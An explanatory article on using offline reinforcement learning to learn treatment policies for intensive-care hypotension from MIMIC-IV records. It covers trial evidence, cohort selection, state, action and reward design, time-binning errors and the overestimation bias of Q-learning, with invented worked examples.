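# Learning treatment policies for low blood pressure in intensive care from the MIMIC-IV database: offline methods, validation and risks

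## Low blood pressure in intensive care and the language of treatment policies

Hypotension is blood pressure too low to supply the organs. Intensive-care doctors usually diagnose it when the mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, falls below 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg). The two main treatments are fluid boluses and vasopressors. A fluid bolus is a volume of fluid, often half a litre or a litre, given quickly into a vein. A vasopressor is a drug, such as norepinephrine or vasopressin, that raises pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Every hour or so, doctors decide again which to give and how much, and clinical trials provide evidence for only part of that decision.

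Some researchers have therefore turned to the records of past patients, including those in MIMIC-IV, a de-identified database of hospital and intensive-care stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They try to learn a policy, a rule that assigns a treatment to each patient state. They use offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from a fixed set of past decisions and outcomes without trying treatments on patients.

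### What low pressure does to the organs

The brain and kidneys can keep their blood flow steady as pressure drops because their small vessels widen. This works only down to a threshold. Below it, flow falls linearly with pressure, according to the German *S3 guideline on sepsis* (2025). The threshold also varies between people. *Applied physiology at the bedside* explains that long-standing high blood pressure shifts the whole curve relating flow to pressure towards higher pressures, so a MAP of 70, ample for most patients, may already leave these patients' organs short of blood.

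In hospital records, low blood pressure is associated with higher mortality. Vincent, Nielsen and colleagues (2018), in *Mean arterial pressure and mortality in patients with distributive shock*, studied 5,347 admissions in MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV. All the patients had shock caused by widened blood vessels and had received vasopressors for at least six hours. For every extra two hours in a patient's longest spell below 65 mmHg, mortality in intensive care rose by an average of 5.1 percentage points. The increase was 7.9 points for spells below 60 mmHg and 14.4 points for spells below 55. Of these patients, 62% spent at least two consecutive hours below 65 mmHg. Khanna, Kinoshita and colleagues (2023), in *Association of systolic, diastolic, mean, and pulse pressure with morbidity and mortality*, studied 77,328 patients with sepsis (organ failure brought on by infection) in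 364 American units and estimated that the risk of death starts to rise below a MAP of about 69 mmHg.

These are associations, which do not establish cause. In the Boston data, vasopressor dose predicted death about as strongly as low pressure did. Predicted mortality was 14.7% for patients whose dose peaked in the lowest band and 53.8% for those in one of the higher bands. Sicker patients need more of the drug, which very likely explains at least part of the difference. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, and it may also explain part of the link between pressure and death.

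Although hours below 65 mmHg predict death in the records, two randomised trials found no clear survival benefit from higher blood pressure targets. One, summarised in the German guideline, compared targets of 65–70 and 80–85 mmHg in septic shock, the form of sepsis in which blood pressure collapses. After 28 days, 34.0% of patients in the lower group and 36.6% in the higher group had died, a difference that chance could easily explain. Heart rhythm disturbances were more common with the higher target. The other large trial allowed somewhat lower pressures in patients aged over 65. MacKay, Piper and Docherty (2026), in *Targeting and monitoring mean arterial pressure in critical illness*, interpret it as showing that this is probably safe and perhaps better.

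The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which issues the main international guidelines, recommends an initial MAP target of 65 mmHg and suggests 60–65 mmHg for patients aged 65 or over. Its first-choice vasopressor is norepinephrine, and it suggests adding vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose keeps rising. But doctors' targets vary. MacKay and colleagues interviewed 18 consultants at one Edinburgh unit, of whom twelve used 65 mmHg as their standard target and six used something else.

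### Two treatments and the room that trials leave

A fluid bolus returns more blood to the heart, which then pumps more with each beat if it has the reserve to respond. *Precision fluid therapy in sepsis* estimates that roughly half of unstable intensive-care patients do not respond at any given moment. Some who do respond cannot tolerate the fluid, which collects in the lungs or congests the kidneys. The benefit may also be brief. *Fluids or vasopressors for the initial resuscitation of septic shock* (Macdonald, Peake and colleagues, 2022) notes that improvements in circulation after a bolus typically fade.

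Norepinephrine tightens the arteries and pushes blood from the veins back towards the heart, as *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle* explains. Too much tightening is dangerous. *Early multimodal vasopressor strategy in septic shock (TRICYCLE)*, a trial protocol, lists harms that include loss of blood supply to the gut and fingers, fast heart rhythms from norepinephrine, and reduced blood flow to the heart muscle from vasopressin.

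Treatment varies widely because there are harms on both sides and little firm evidence. *The Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation* (Keijzers, Macdonald and colleagues, 2020) followed 591 emergency patients with suspected sepsis whose pressure stayed low after a first litre of fluid. By 24 hours, these patients had received between 1 and 12.2 litres, and 30% had started a vasopressor. Differences between patients explain some of this variation, but the range is wide enough that doctors' habits must play a part too.

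The same research network then ran a randomised trial, ARISE FLUIDS, which was published in June in the *New England Journal of Medicine* as *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (Peake, Macdonald and Howe, 2026). Researchers randomly assigned 1,000 adults with septic shock in emergency departments to one of two strategies for the next 6 to 24 hours. In one arm, doctors restricted fluid and started vasopressors early. In the other, they gave more fluid and delayed vasopressors. According to the trial-appraisal site Critical Care Reviews, the median patient received 500 mL of fluid in the first six hours in the vasopressor arm and 1,500 mL in the fluids arm, and vasopressors started after 0.4 hours and 1.4 hours respectively.

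Patients in both arms spent a median of 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −2.7 to 2.7 days. By day 90, 16.4% of the vasopressor arm and 14.4% of the fluids arm had died, which is compatible with no difference or a modest one in either direction. Doctors reported fluid on the lungs in 5.0% of the fluids arm and 0.6% of the vasopressor arm, but they knew which treatment each patient had received, so this difference may be somewhat inflated.

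Morgenstern (2026), in *ARISE FLUIDS*, an appraisal for emergency doctors, notes that the trial's investigators randomised only 1,000 of 2,080 eligible patients. They most often left patients out because the patients clearly needed fluid or had an illness that limits how much they can be given. The result therefore applies to patients for whom either strategy looked reasonable. Morgenstern also notes that two earlier trials, CLOVERS and CLASSIC, had the same result in patients enrolled later in their illness.

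The two strategies may have tied on average because some patients do better with early vasopressors and others with fluid. A rule learned from records that told these patients apart would then beat both strategies. Alternatively, the choice may matter little within the range that doctors already consider reasonable. The trial's planned subgroup analyses, by lactate (a blood marker that rises in shock), severity and source of infection among others, found no convincing evidence that any group did better with one strategy. This is only weak evidence against the first explanation, because 1,000 patients are few for finding subgroups and because both arms fixed a strategy at the outset, whereas a policy would revise its choice every hour.

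### One patient, four hours

Reinforcement learning can describe treatment that is revised every hour, as in this invented example. A 58-year-old woman is in septic shock from pneumonia. She has already received 1.5 litres of fluid, and her MAP is 57. A doctor reviews her treatment at the start of each of four hours.

| Hour | MAP at start | Treatment | MAP at end | Reward | Weight | Weighted reward |
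|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | Fluid bolus | 61 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 61 | Fluid bolus and vasopressor | 67 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 67 | Vasopressor | 71 | 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.648 |
| 4 | 71 | Neither | 66 | 1 | 0.729 | 0.729 |

The **state** is the description of the patient at the start of an hour. It has to include recent treatment as well as MAP, laboratory results, urine output and similar measurements, because a MAP of 67 with a vasopressor running, as in hour 3, is more worrying than 67 without one. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses 123 variables. The mathematics assumes that the current state and action carry all the information relevant to what happens next, which is called the Markov property. Real records do not fully satisfy this assumption, because a doctor may notice mottled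 skin or confusion that never reaches the database.

**Action.** The action is the treatment for that hour. Zhang and colleagues allowed four options: fluids only, vasopressors only, both, or neither. They acknowledge that leaving out dose and choice of drug is a simplification.

The **reward** is a score for each hour. Here the patient earns 1 point if her MAP is between 65 and 80 at the end of the hour, and loses 0.2 points for any hour on a vasopressor. This rule is made up for the example, but *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its hypotension reward on the same two aims, keeping MAP between 65 and 80 and avoiding overuse of vasopressors.

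Together with the probabilities of moving from one state to the next and a discount factor, these make up a Markov decision process, the standard model of a problem in which someone decides repeatedly and each choice affects the next situation. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that shrinks later rewards. The return is the discounted sum of all the rewards. With γ = 0.9, hers is:

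G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄
= 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.81 × 0.8 + 0.729 × 1
= 2.097

The first bolus brought no reward in its own hour, but it still gets credit in the return for the better hours that followed, which is why sequences are scored instead of single steps. With γ = 0, only the first hour would count and her return would be 0. The choice of γ matters more over a long stay. A reward one day away keeps about 8% of its weight when γ is 0.9 per hour and about 62% when it is 0.98.

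The reward in this example does not penalise giving fluid, so an algorithm that maximised it could keep giving fluid as long as the pressure held, and fill the patient's lungs. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, makes the general point that a policy can exploit what the reward omits and still be mathematically optimal. Less obvious choices in the reward can also affect the policy. Zhang and colleagues learned policies under three rewards, one based on MAP, one on the predicted risk of death and one on final survival. The three policies mostly agreed, but for one group of patients with borderline low pressure, the MAP-based policy favoured vasopressors, as the clinicians did, while the other two favoured no treatment.

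A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The behaviour policy is the clinicians' treatment pattern that produced the records. Nobody wrote this policy down, so researchers estimate it from how often clinicians chose each treatment in similar states, as *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes.

Suppose the records hold 40 earlier patients whose condition was similar to this woman's in hour 1. Clinicians gave 25 of them fluids only, with an average return of 2.0, and 15 a vasopressor only, with an average return of 2.4. The behaviour policy in her state is therefore 62.5% fluids and 37.5% vasopressor. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) uses the next three terms to build Decision Points RL, a learning method that it tests on hypotensive patients.

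- The **Q-value** of an action in a state is the expected return after taking that action and following a given policy from then on. For the clinicians' policy the estimates are 2.0 for fluids and 2.4 for the vasopressor.
- The **V-value** of a state is the expected return from following the policy from the start, with no action fixed in advance. Here it is 0.625 × 2.0 + 0.375 × 2.4 = 2.15.
- The **advantage** of an action is its Q-value minus the V-value. The vasopressor has an advantage of +0.25 and fluids −0.15.

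An algorithm searching for a better policy would recommend the vasopressor more often in this state. Whether it should depends on why those 15 patients received one. If their doctors chose it because they had strong hearts and clear lungs, and the database recorded neither, the 2.4 is due more to the patients' health than to the drug's effect.

### Why the algorithm has to work from records

Reinforcement learning in a game or a simulator avoids this problem by experiment. The program tries an action, records the result and adjusts, and over many attempts it tries both good and bad actions. With patients in shock, that would mean withholding treatment at a MAP of 50 to find out what happens. Zhao writes that healthcare applications are mostly offline because such exploration is unacceptable.

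Trials do experiment on patients, but under much tighter limits. In ARISE FLUIDS, doctors already used both strategies, clinicians could give rescue treatment, and the trial excluded patients for whom either strategy looked unsuitable. Comparing those two strategies took 51 hospitals, whereas four possible actions in each of four hours make 256 possible sequences, even without counting different doses or longer stays.

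Hospital records provide many cases, but researchers don't control the treatments and can observe only what clinicians chose to do. Zhang and colleagues drew 15,653 intensive-care stays with hypotension from MIMIC-III alone. None of the 40 invented patients went untreated, so their data give no basis for estimating the Q-value of "neither". An algorithm that fits a smooth function across states and actions will still produce an estimate, and if it happens to be high, the learned policy will leave the patient untreated. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) describes this as extrapolation error, in which patchy coverage of states and actions biases the value estimates and function fitting compounds the bias.

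Any rule learned this way therefore raises three questions. The first is whether the algorithm has learned the effect of a vasopressor on patients like this woman or the habits of the doctors who decided which patients got one. The second is how anyone can tell whether the rule is good, when no patient has ever been treated by it and the only evidence comes from patients whom doctors treated by other rules. The third is what happens if the rule is wrong, since the doctor may be too busy to notice, and one kind of mistake can fill the lungs with fluid while the other can cut off blood to the gut.

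## Turning MIMIC-IV records into decision data

The 40 patients in the earlier worked example were already labelled with a state, a treatment and a return. MIMIC-IV has no such labels. Each row in its tables records a patient, a time and an event, such as a blood pressure reading, a laboratory result or a change in the rate of a drip. Before an algorithm can learn from these rows, researchers have to decide which patients to include, where one decision ends and the next begins, which doses count as the same treatment, and what counts as a good result. All of these choices discard information, and a careless choice about timing can make a drug's effect seem to come before the drug was given.

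### What the database holds

The MIMIC-IV database covers people who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit of Beth Israel Deaconess between 2008 and 2022 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*). It holds records for 364,627 people, of whom 65,366 had a total of 94,458 intensive-care stays. In the autumn of 2026, version 3.1, released in October 2024, was still the latest on PhysioNet, which distributes the data to approved researchers.

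The intensive-care tables come from MetaVision, the unit's charting system. Separate tables hold the fluids and drugs given, urine and other losses, and charted observations such as blood pressure and level of consciousness. Laboratory results come from the hospital-wide record.

Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, built a hypotension dataset from MIMIC-III whose design later studies have largely copied. They note that staff record most vital signs at least once an hour. Other measurements are much rarer. Kuo, Polizzotto and colleagues (2022), in *The Health Gym*, adapted that dataset to 3,910 patients with 48 hourly rows each, and released a synthetic copy that imitates its statistics. In the copy, new measurements turn up this often:

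| Measurement | Share of hours with a new value | Roughly one every |
|---|---|---|
| Urine output | 36.9% | 3 hours |
| Glasgow Coma Scale (level of consciousness) | 18.5% | 5 hours |
| Inspired oxygen | 7.5% | 13 hours |
| Creatinine (kidney function) | 4.7% | 21 hours |
| Lactate | 3.0% | 33 hours |
| Oxygen pressure in the blood | 2.4% | 41 hours |
| Liver enzymes | 1.5% | 67 hours |

Lactate is missing from about 97% of hours. This figure is probably close but may not be exact.

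To protect privacy, Johnson and colleagues shifted each patient's dates by a single random offset into the years 2100 to 2200. The time between one patient's events stays exact, so the timing of treatments is preserved. The shifted dates don't show which patients were treated earlier, but each patient has a label for a three-year period, such as 2014–2016. Doctors' use of fluids may have changed between 2008 and 2022, and researchers can track such changes only by three-year period.

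The database builders deliberately did not clean the data, so implausible values remain. In the intensive-care tables, staff identifiers show who typed an entry, who may not be the person who chose or gave the treatment. Dates of death are more complete than in most hospital data because they come from state as well as hospital records and cover deaths up to one year after a patient's last discharge.

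Much of the hypotension work so far has used MIMIC-III, which covers 2001 to 2012. Zhang and colleagues and Gottesman and colleagues both used only its MetaVision stays, which Zhang and colleagues date from 2008 onwards. Their patients therefore come from the same hospital, charting system and years as the early part of MIMIC-IV. Many are probably the same people, so a rule that does well in both databases has not passed two independent tests. Sharma and colleagues cite the MIMIC-IV paper as the source of their hypotension cohort, although their main text names MIMIC-III once.

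### Choosing the patients

Sharma and colleagues include patients with at least seven MAP readings below 65 mmHg in the first 72 hours of intensive care. Gottesman and colleagues also require seven low readings, and the patient must be over 18, in a medical rather than surgical unit, and on the first intensive-care stay of that admission, which must last at least 24 hours. They use only the first 48 hours because the intensive-care specialist on the team advised that doctors treat later hypotension quite differently.

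These filters reduce about 60,000 intensive-care admissions to 1,733. Zhang and colleagues required only three low readings and a first stay, and kept 15,653 stays from the same database. Who counts as a "hypotensive patient" in this literature therefore depends partly on the filter, and two policies that recommend different treatments may have been trained on different kinds of patient.

The seven-reading rule introduces a subtler bias, because it selects patients using readings taken after their pressure first falls below 65. Suppose two patients both have a MAP of 57. One gets a vasopressor and is back above 65 after three low readings. The other gets a fluid bolus and stays low for seven. Only the second patient enters the cohort. The rule therefore excludes the most successes for whichever treatment works fastest, so that treatment's average return in the data is too low. The size of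 the bias depends on how often one early treatment is enough to correct the low pressure, which cannot be measured from the cohort alone.

Whether a patient meets the rule also depends on how often staff take readings. A patient charted every 15 minutes can collect seven low values in an hour and a half, whereas a patient charted hourly needs six hours. Requiring a 24-hour stay excludes patients who died on the first day, when treatment may have mattered most, and those who recovered quickly enough to leave.

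### From timestamps to a patient state

Zhang and colleagues divide the first 72 hours of each stay into hourly bins. If staff took several readings in an hour, they use the last valid one. If staff took none, they carry the previous value forward. Sharma and colleagues do not give the length of their time steps, but their 500 training patients have 28,944 steps in total, about 58 each. If they also kept only the first 72 hours, that average is consistent with hourly steps and rules out four-hour steps, which would give each patient at most 18.

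Keeping the last value hides whatever happened earlier in the hour. A MAP of 48 at 10:10 that recovers to 66 by 10:50 goes into the data as 66. For blood pressure, Gottesman and colleagues instead kept the lowest value since the previous step. This preserves the dip but also lets in false readings. In one of their patients, the MAP dropped sharply and nobody treated it. Because the patient was alert, passing normal amounts of urine and otherwise stable in the surrounding hours, the specialist judged the drop a measurement error or a harmless blip. Deleting that one step out of 6,863 changed the estimated value of the policy they were testing by 29%. Once they replaced the reading with the patient's last normal value, 80 mmHg, the step no longer stood out.

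Carrying values forward makes old information look current. A lactate of 4.2 measured at hour 2 may still be the recorded value at hour 30, when the shock may have resolved or become much worse. Where a test was never done, Gottesman and colleagues fill in the population median, so an untested patient looks like an average one. They therefore add yes/no flags for whether staff have ever measured each of six quantities. Their reasoning is that doctors order a lactate when they are worried, so the order is informative whatever the result.

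An "ever recorded" flag is the same whether a result is one hour old or 60 hours old. Zhang and colleagues use finer flags for the past hour, the past eight hours and the whole stay. Both kinds of flag reflect doctors' decisions about testing as well as the patient's condition. In a hospital that measures lactate in everyone on arrival, an "ever recorded" flag for lactate would be the same for every patient and so carry no information.

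Sharma and colleagues describe each patient with 29 features, all taken from the earlier dataset:

| Group | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements (11) | MAP, urine output, lactate, inspired oxygen, Glasgow Coma Scale | 15 each |
| | Systolic and diastolic pressure, two liver enzymes | 5 each |
| | Creatinine, oxygen pressure in the blood | 3 each |
| Recording flags (8) | Inspired oxygen ever recorded | 15 |
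| | Lactate ever recorded | 10 |
| | Each liver enzyme ever recorded; urine output or coma score recorded since the last action | 5 each |
| | Creatinine or blood oxygen ever recorded | 3 each |
| Past treatment (10) | Last fluid and vasopressor level (six flags); total doses over the stay and over the last eight hours (four) | 15 each |

The method finds similar past patients by weighted Euclidean distance, the square root of the weighted sum of squared differences between two patients' features. The weights set how much each feature counts. Gottesman and colleagues chose them with their specialist, and Sharma and colleagues treated them separately from the step of raising lactate from 10 to 15. The weights are a clinician's judgement of what matters and were not fitted to outcomes by an algorithm.

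The weights on past treatment add up to 150 out of 302, so "similar patients" are, to a large extent, patients whom doctors have treated similarly so far. This is sensible because recent treatment is part of the state, but it makes it harder to find two similar patients whose doctors treated them differently early on.

The list has no heart rate, age, body weight or diagnosis, though Zhang and colleagues include several of these. Patients with and without heart failure can share all 29 values, which leaves room for confounding by indication. Adding features would help, but each one makes close matches rarer.

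### Sixteen actions

The Decision Points study uses 16 actions, four levels of fluid combined with four levels of vasopressor. Gottesman and colleagues, who set up the scheme, spell out the levels:

| Level | Fluid bolus (mL) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per hour, as norepinephrine) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 250 to under 500 | above 0 to under 8.1 |
| Medium | 500 to under 1,000 | 8.1 to under 21.58 |
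| High | 1,000 or more | 21.58 or more |

The fluid levels follow the usual bolus sizes of 500 and 1,000 mL, and the vasopressor levels divide the observed doses into thirds. Only saline, lactated Ringer's solution (a similar fluid with added minerals) and blood products count as fluid. A dose must also be at least 250 mL and be given in full within an hour, so a litre given over three hours counts as no fluid.

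Vasopressors differ in strength, so their doses need a common scale. The conversion to norepinephrine equivalents multiplies a vasopressin rate, in units per minute, by 5 and a phenylephrine rate by 0.45. For example, a patient might receive 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kg per minute and 0.03 units of vasopressin per minute. The vasopressin counts as 0.03 × 5 = 0.15, so the total is 0.25 micrograms per kg per minute, or 15 per hour, which is the medium level. A patient on 0.25 of norepinephrine alone is assigned the same action.

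A policy with these 16 actions therefore cannot represent the guidelines' advice on when to add vasopressin. The medium band is also wide, from 0.135 to 0.36 micrograms per kg per minute, so a doctor can more than double the dose without changing the action in the data.

Even this coarse grid has too many actions for the number of treated hours. In the MIMIC-III data of Zhang and colleagues, doctors gave no treatment in 83% of hourly steps, vasopressors alone in 12%, fluids alone in 3% and both in 2%. In the synthetic copy by Kuo and colleagues, a low fluid dose occurs in 0.28% of hours and a high vasopressor dose in 3.83%. If the two were independent, the training set of 28,944 steps would contain about three cases of the combination. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because patients on vasopressors also receive more fluid, but it would still be far below the 50 similar cases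 that the Decision Points method required in its reported run. This is the main reason to use only four actions, as Zhang and colleagues did.

"None" is the most common action and the least informative. Gottesman and colleagues point out that the database rarely records a decision not to treat. An hour without an entry may mean that a doctor considered a bolus and decided to wait, that the patient was stable and nobody considered treatment, or that the doctor was busy with another patient.

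### Scoring the result

The reward is where researchers state what treatment is for. Gottesman and colleagues score each step by the MAP in the next state, with an exception for patients whose kidneys are still working. Writing m for that MAP in mmHg and u for urine output in mL per hour, the reward r is:

- r = 0 if m ≥ 65, or if m ≥ 55 and u ≥ 30
- otherwise, r = −0.05 + 0.01 × (m − 60) for m from 60 to 65
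- r = −0.15 + 0.02 × (m − 55) for m from 55 to 60
- r = −1 + (0.85 / 15) × (m − 40) for m from 40 to 55

A patient with a mean arterial pressure (MAP) of 57 mmHg who passes 20 mL of urine an hour scores −0.15 + 0.02 × 2 = −0.11. If she passes 40 mL an hour, she scores 0. At 50 mmHg she scores −0.43 however much urine she passes. The score rises fastest at the lowest pressures, so raising MAP from 45 to 50 adds about 0.28, while raising it from 60 to 65 adds 0.05. This matches the clinical view that a MAP of 62 is a mild concern and a MAP of 45 is an emergency.

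The urine exception guards against treating a low pressure when the organs are fine. But new urine readings are recorded in only about a third of hours, so an old reading can cancel the penalty for a current low pressure. The reward also does not penalise treatment. The invented woman with pneumonia ended her four hours at 61, 67, 71 and 66 mmHg, which scores −0.04, 0, 0 and 0 under this rule if her urine output is low. She would score the same if reaching those pressures had taken three more litres of fluid. Trials have not shown that higher pressure targets save lives, so a policy can score well without reducing deaths.

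Rewards based on survival avoid that problem. Zhang and colleagues tried a reward of 1 for patients alive 30 days after admission to intensive care and 0 for those who had died. This measures what patients care about. But 11% of their patients died, for many reasons besides blood pressure, and each patient's single reward has to cover up to 72 hours of decisions, so the effect of one bolus at hour 5 is very hard to detect.

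They compromised by scoring each step as the negative of the observed death rate among patients in the same condition who received the same treatment. This gives each decision an immediate reward based on a distant outcome, but it also builds confounding by indication into that reward.

Another option is to add the two kinds of reward together. OVISS, a study of when to start vasopressin in septic shock, gave −20 for a death and +1 for each reduction in the norepinephrine dose, so without discounting, 20 reductions offset the penalty for one death. *ABC's of AI*, a guide to such studies for clinicians, warns that these weights are not empirically calibrated and that small repeated rewards can add up to outweigh the large one.

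Sharma and colleagues do not state which reward they used for the hypotension patients. Anyone repeating the work would have to guess, and their guess would change what "better than usual care" means in the results.

### When the effect comes before the cause

Binning can also corrupt the order of events. Suppose a patient's chart reads as follows. Her MAP is 57 at 9:50 and 55 at 10:05. A nurse starts norepinephrine at 10:15. Her MAP is 68 at 10:50 and, with the drug still running, 70 at 11:50. With hourly bins and the last value kept, the three hours look like this:

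| Hour | Last MAP in the hour | Treatment in the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 10 | 57 | None |
| 10 to 11 | 68 | Norepinephrine |
| 11 to 12 | 70 | Norepinephrine |

The obvious way to turn this into decisions is to pair the state and the treatment from the same row. Shifting the treatments by one row gives a very different account:

| Pairing | State (MAP) | Action | MAP one step later |
|---|---|---|---|
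| Same hour | 57 | None | 68 |
| Same hour | 68 | Norepinephrine | 70 |
| Shifted | 57 | Norepinephrine | 68 |
| Shifted | 68 | Norepinephrine | 70 |

In the same-hour version, doing nothing at a MAP of 57 appears to raise the pressure by 11 points, and the doctor appears to give norepinephrine at a MAP of 68, when the pressure is already fine. The drug raised the pressure to 68, but the data record that value as the condition that prompted the drug. An algorithm trained on many such patients would learn to leave low pressure untreated and would attribute the drug's benefit to whatever was done the hour before.

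The error can be fixed by building the state from one window and taking the action from the next. Sun and Tang (2025) do this in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, where everything measured in a window forms the state and the treatment in the following window is the response to it. Tang and colleagues examine how the error affects policies for sepsis in *Off by a beat* (2026).

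However, the shift can pair a treatment with outdated measurements. The doctor in the example acted at 10:15 on a pressure of 55, but the shifted data pair her action with the 57 from 9:50. That gap is harmless, but with four-hour windows, a treatment may start almost four hours after the last measurement in its state. A patient who collapsed in between would seem to receive emergency doses for no reason.

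It is partly unclear whether the hypotension studies avoid the error. Zhang and colleagues describe their hourly bins in detail but do not mention shifting the treatments. They also merge consecutive hours that a patient spends in one cluster of similar states and label the whole spell with every treatment given during it. Someone who gets fluids and, two hours later, a vasopressor therefore counts as having received both at once. Patients who fail to improve stay in a cluster longer and so collect more treatments, which would make "both" look worse than it is. Sharma and colleagues do not say how they line up states and actions. Kuo and colleagues provide hourly rows that list each hour's pressure beside the same hour's doses, and they leave the pairing to the user, so anyone who reads a row as "state, then action" makes the error.

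Gottesman and colleagues largely avoid this problem by not using equal time bins. They mark a decision time whenever a doctor starts, stops or changes a treatment, then drop it if there is no MAP reading between it and the previous one. They add a decision time wherever the MAP falls below 60 with no other decision within an hour, to represent the choice not to treat, and add more to fill any gap longer than four hours. The state uses measurements up to the decision time, the action is the treatment between that time and the next, and the reward comes from the following state, so the dose falls between the pressure that prompted it and the pressure that resulted. A stay has between 7 and 49 steps, with a median of 18.

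Because the time steps depend on what doctors did, a policy at the bedside would not know in advance when the next decision was due. No rule for dividing time into steps can correct a wrong timestamp, either. In one patient, consciousness and blood pressure fell suddenly, but treatment appeared only at the next step. The specialist attributed this to a recording error, and the researchers moved two fluid treatments one step earlier. They found the case only because it had an unusually large effect on their results, so similar errors with smaller effects almost certainly remain.

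In *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022) object more generally that medical decisions do not arrive at fixed intervals and that researchers artificially reshape the data to fit them. A semi-Markov model allows the time between decisions to vary, so it can handle irregular steps like these without treating a 20-minute gap and a four-hour gap as equal.

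### One hour or eight

Most researchers still use fixed time bins, so the length of the bin matters, though the evidence for this comes from sepsis. Of 13 earlier sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list, ten used only four-hour bins, a habit Sun and Tang trace to one influential 2018 paper. Long bins blur both treatments and responses, so that an urgent bolus and a slow drip of the same volume become the same action. In Sun and Tang's scheme, which scales fluid levels to the length of the bin, a single 500 mL bolus with no other fluid falls in the highest of four dose levels if the bin is one hour, the second highest at two hours, the third at four and the lowest at eight.

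Sun and Tang compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 stays from MIMIC-III, 5.9% of which ended in death. They trained policies at each length with a method that only considers actions doctors took reasonably often. They tested every policy on records divided into steps of each length, so that policies could be compared on identical test data. The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, so a policy's estimated value is the estimated percentage of patients who survive. The clinicians' value was 94.09. The table gives results for the more stable of the two training setups. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients that would give an equally precise estimate.

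| Policy's step | Value on 1-hour records (95% interval) | Effective sample size | Value on 8-hour records (95% interval) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (93.5–97.9) | 48 | 94.1 (92.2–95.7) | 341 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 (94.1–98.0) | 47 | 94.1 (92.5–96.0) | 327 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 (94.0–99.4) | 26 | 92.7 (90.7–94.8) | 311 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 (91.6–96.4) | 50 | 94.1 (92.0–95.7) | 306 |

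Sun and Tang conclude that steps of one or two hours gave the best and most stable policies. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The intervals overlap heavily, and on hourly records only the two-hour policy's interval lies entirely above the clinicians' figure, by a few hundredths of a point. The four-hour policy has the highest estimate on those records but also the smallest effective sample. In the other training setup, the ranking changed from test to test.

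The comparison also puts policies with short time steps at a disadvantage. When a one-hour policy is tested on eight-hour records, there are no data for the hours in between, so the test repeats the policy's first choice for all eight hours. The test therefore can't measure any benefit from revising the decision every hour.

The sample size columns show that estimates on hourly records rest on the equivalent of 50 or fewer patients, although the test set held roughly 2,750. More steps mean more points at which the learned policy and the doctor disagree, and each disagreement reduces how much that patient's record can contribute to the estimate. Short steps therefore keep causes and effects in order but leave very little data for checking the resulting policy.

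Step length also changes the effect of the discount factor. Sun and Tang report a single value for learning, 0.99 per step. At the start of an 80-hour record, a survival reward at the end therefore keeps about 45% of its weight with one-hour steps and about 91% with eight-hour steps. Some of the difference between the policies may come from this difference in discounting rather than from the time resolution of the patient data.

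For hypotension, hourly steps seem the better default because doctors give a bolus within an hour and its benefit often fades soon afterwards. But the choice needs testing outside the records that produced it. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a 2026 simulation study of regular time bins, reviewed 50 healthcare studies that used offline learning and found that 45 evaluated the policy only on historical data. If researchers binned the test patients the same way as the training patients, a policy that had learned to wait at a MAP of 57 would look just as good in the test.

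## How a policy is learned from past treatment without new trials

Once researchers have arranged the records into states, actions and rewards, they can learn a policy by estimating the return of every action in every state and recommending the action with the highest estimate. This fails on hospital records because some actions have only a handful of recorded cases, and the highest of many uncertain estimates is often too high by chance. Offline methods differ mainly in how they guard against this error.

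### Why the best-looking treatment is often the least tested

Consider a hypothetical state with 430 recorded cases. Clinicians gave a low dose of vasopressor in 300 of them, and 80% of those patients survived. They gave a fluid bolus in 100, and 86% survived. In the other 30 cases, they used ten unusual combinations of doses, three times each. Assume that 80% and 86% are the true survival rates for the first two treatments, free of confounding, and that the true rate for each unusual combination is 50%.

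The chance that all three patients on a given combination survive is 0.5³, or 1 in 8. The chance that this happens for at least one of the ten combinations is 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, or about 74%. When it does, an algorithm that compares averages will recommend that combination over the bolus. Over many such datasets, about 59% of the algorithm's patients would survive, compared with 79% under the clinicians' own mix of treatments. More cases of the bolus would not help, and a finer grid of doses would make the error more likely by creating more rare combinations. With thirty instead of ten, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is 98%.

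When treatment lasts several hours, the error spreads. The standard algorithm, Q-learning, updates its estimates with this rule:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over all the actions a′ available there. Each hour's estimate depends on the next hour's estimate, which researchers call bootstrapping. Suppose that an hour earlier a doctor can choose between treatment X, which brings patients to the state above, where the best care saves 86%, and treatment Y, which brings them to a state where the best care saves 90%. Y is the better choice. But if a combination that looked good by luck has raised the estimate for X's state to 100%, the algorithm recommends X and then that combination, and the patient's real chance of survival is 50%. Thousands of extra cases of X and Y would not correct this, because the error is in the later hour's estimate. Because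 the rule takes a maximum at every step, it passes overestimates back to earlier hours and leaves out underestimates.

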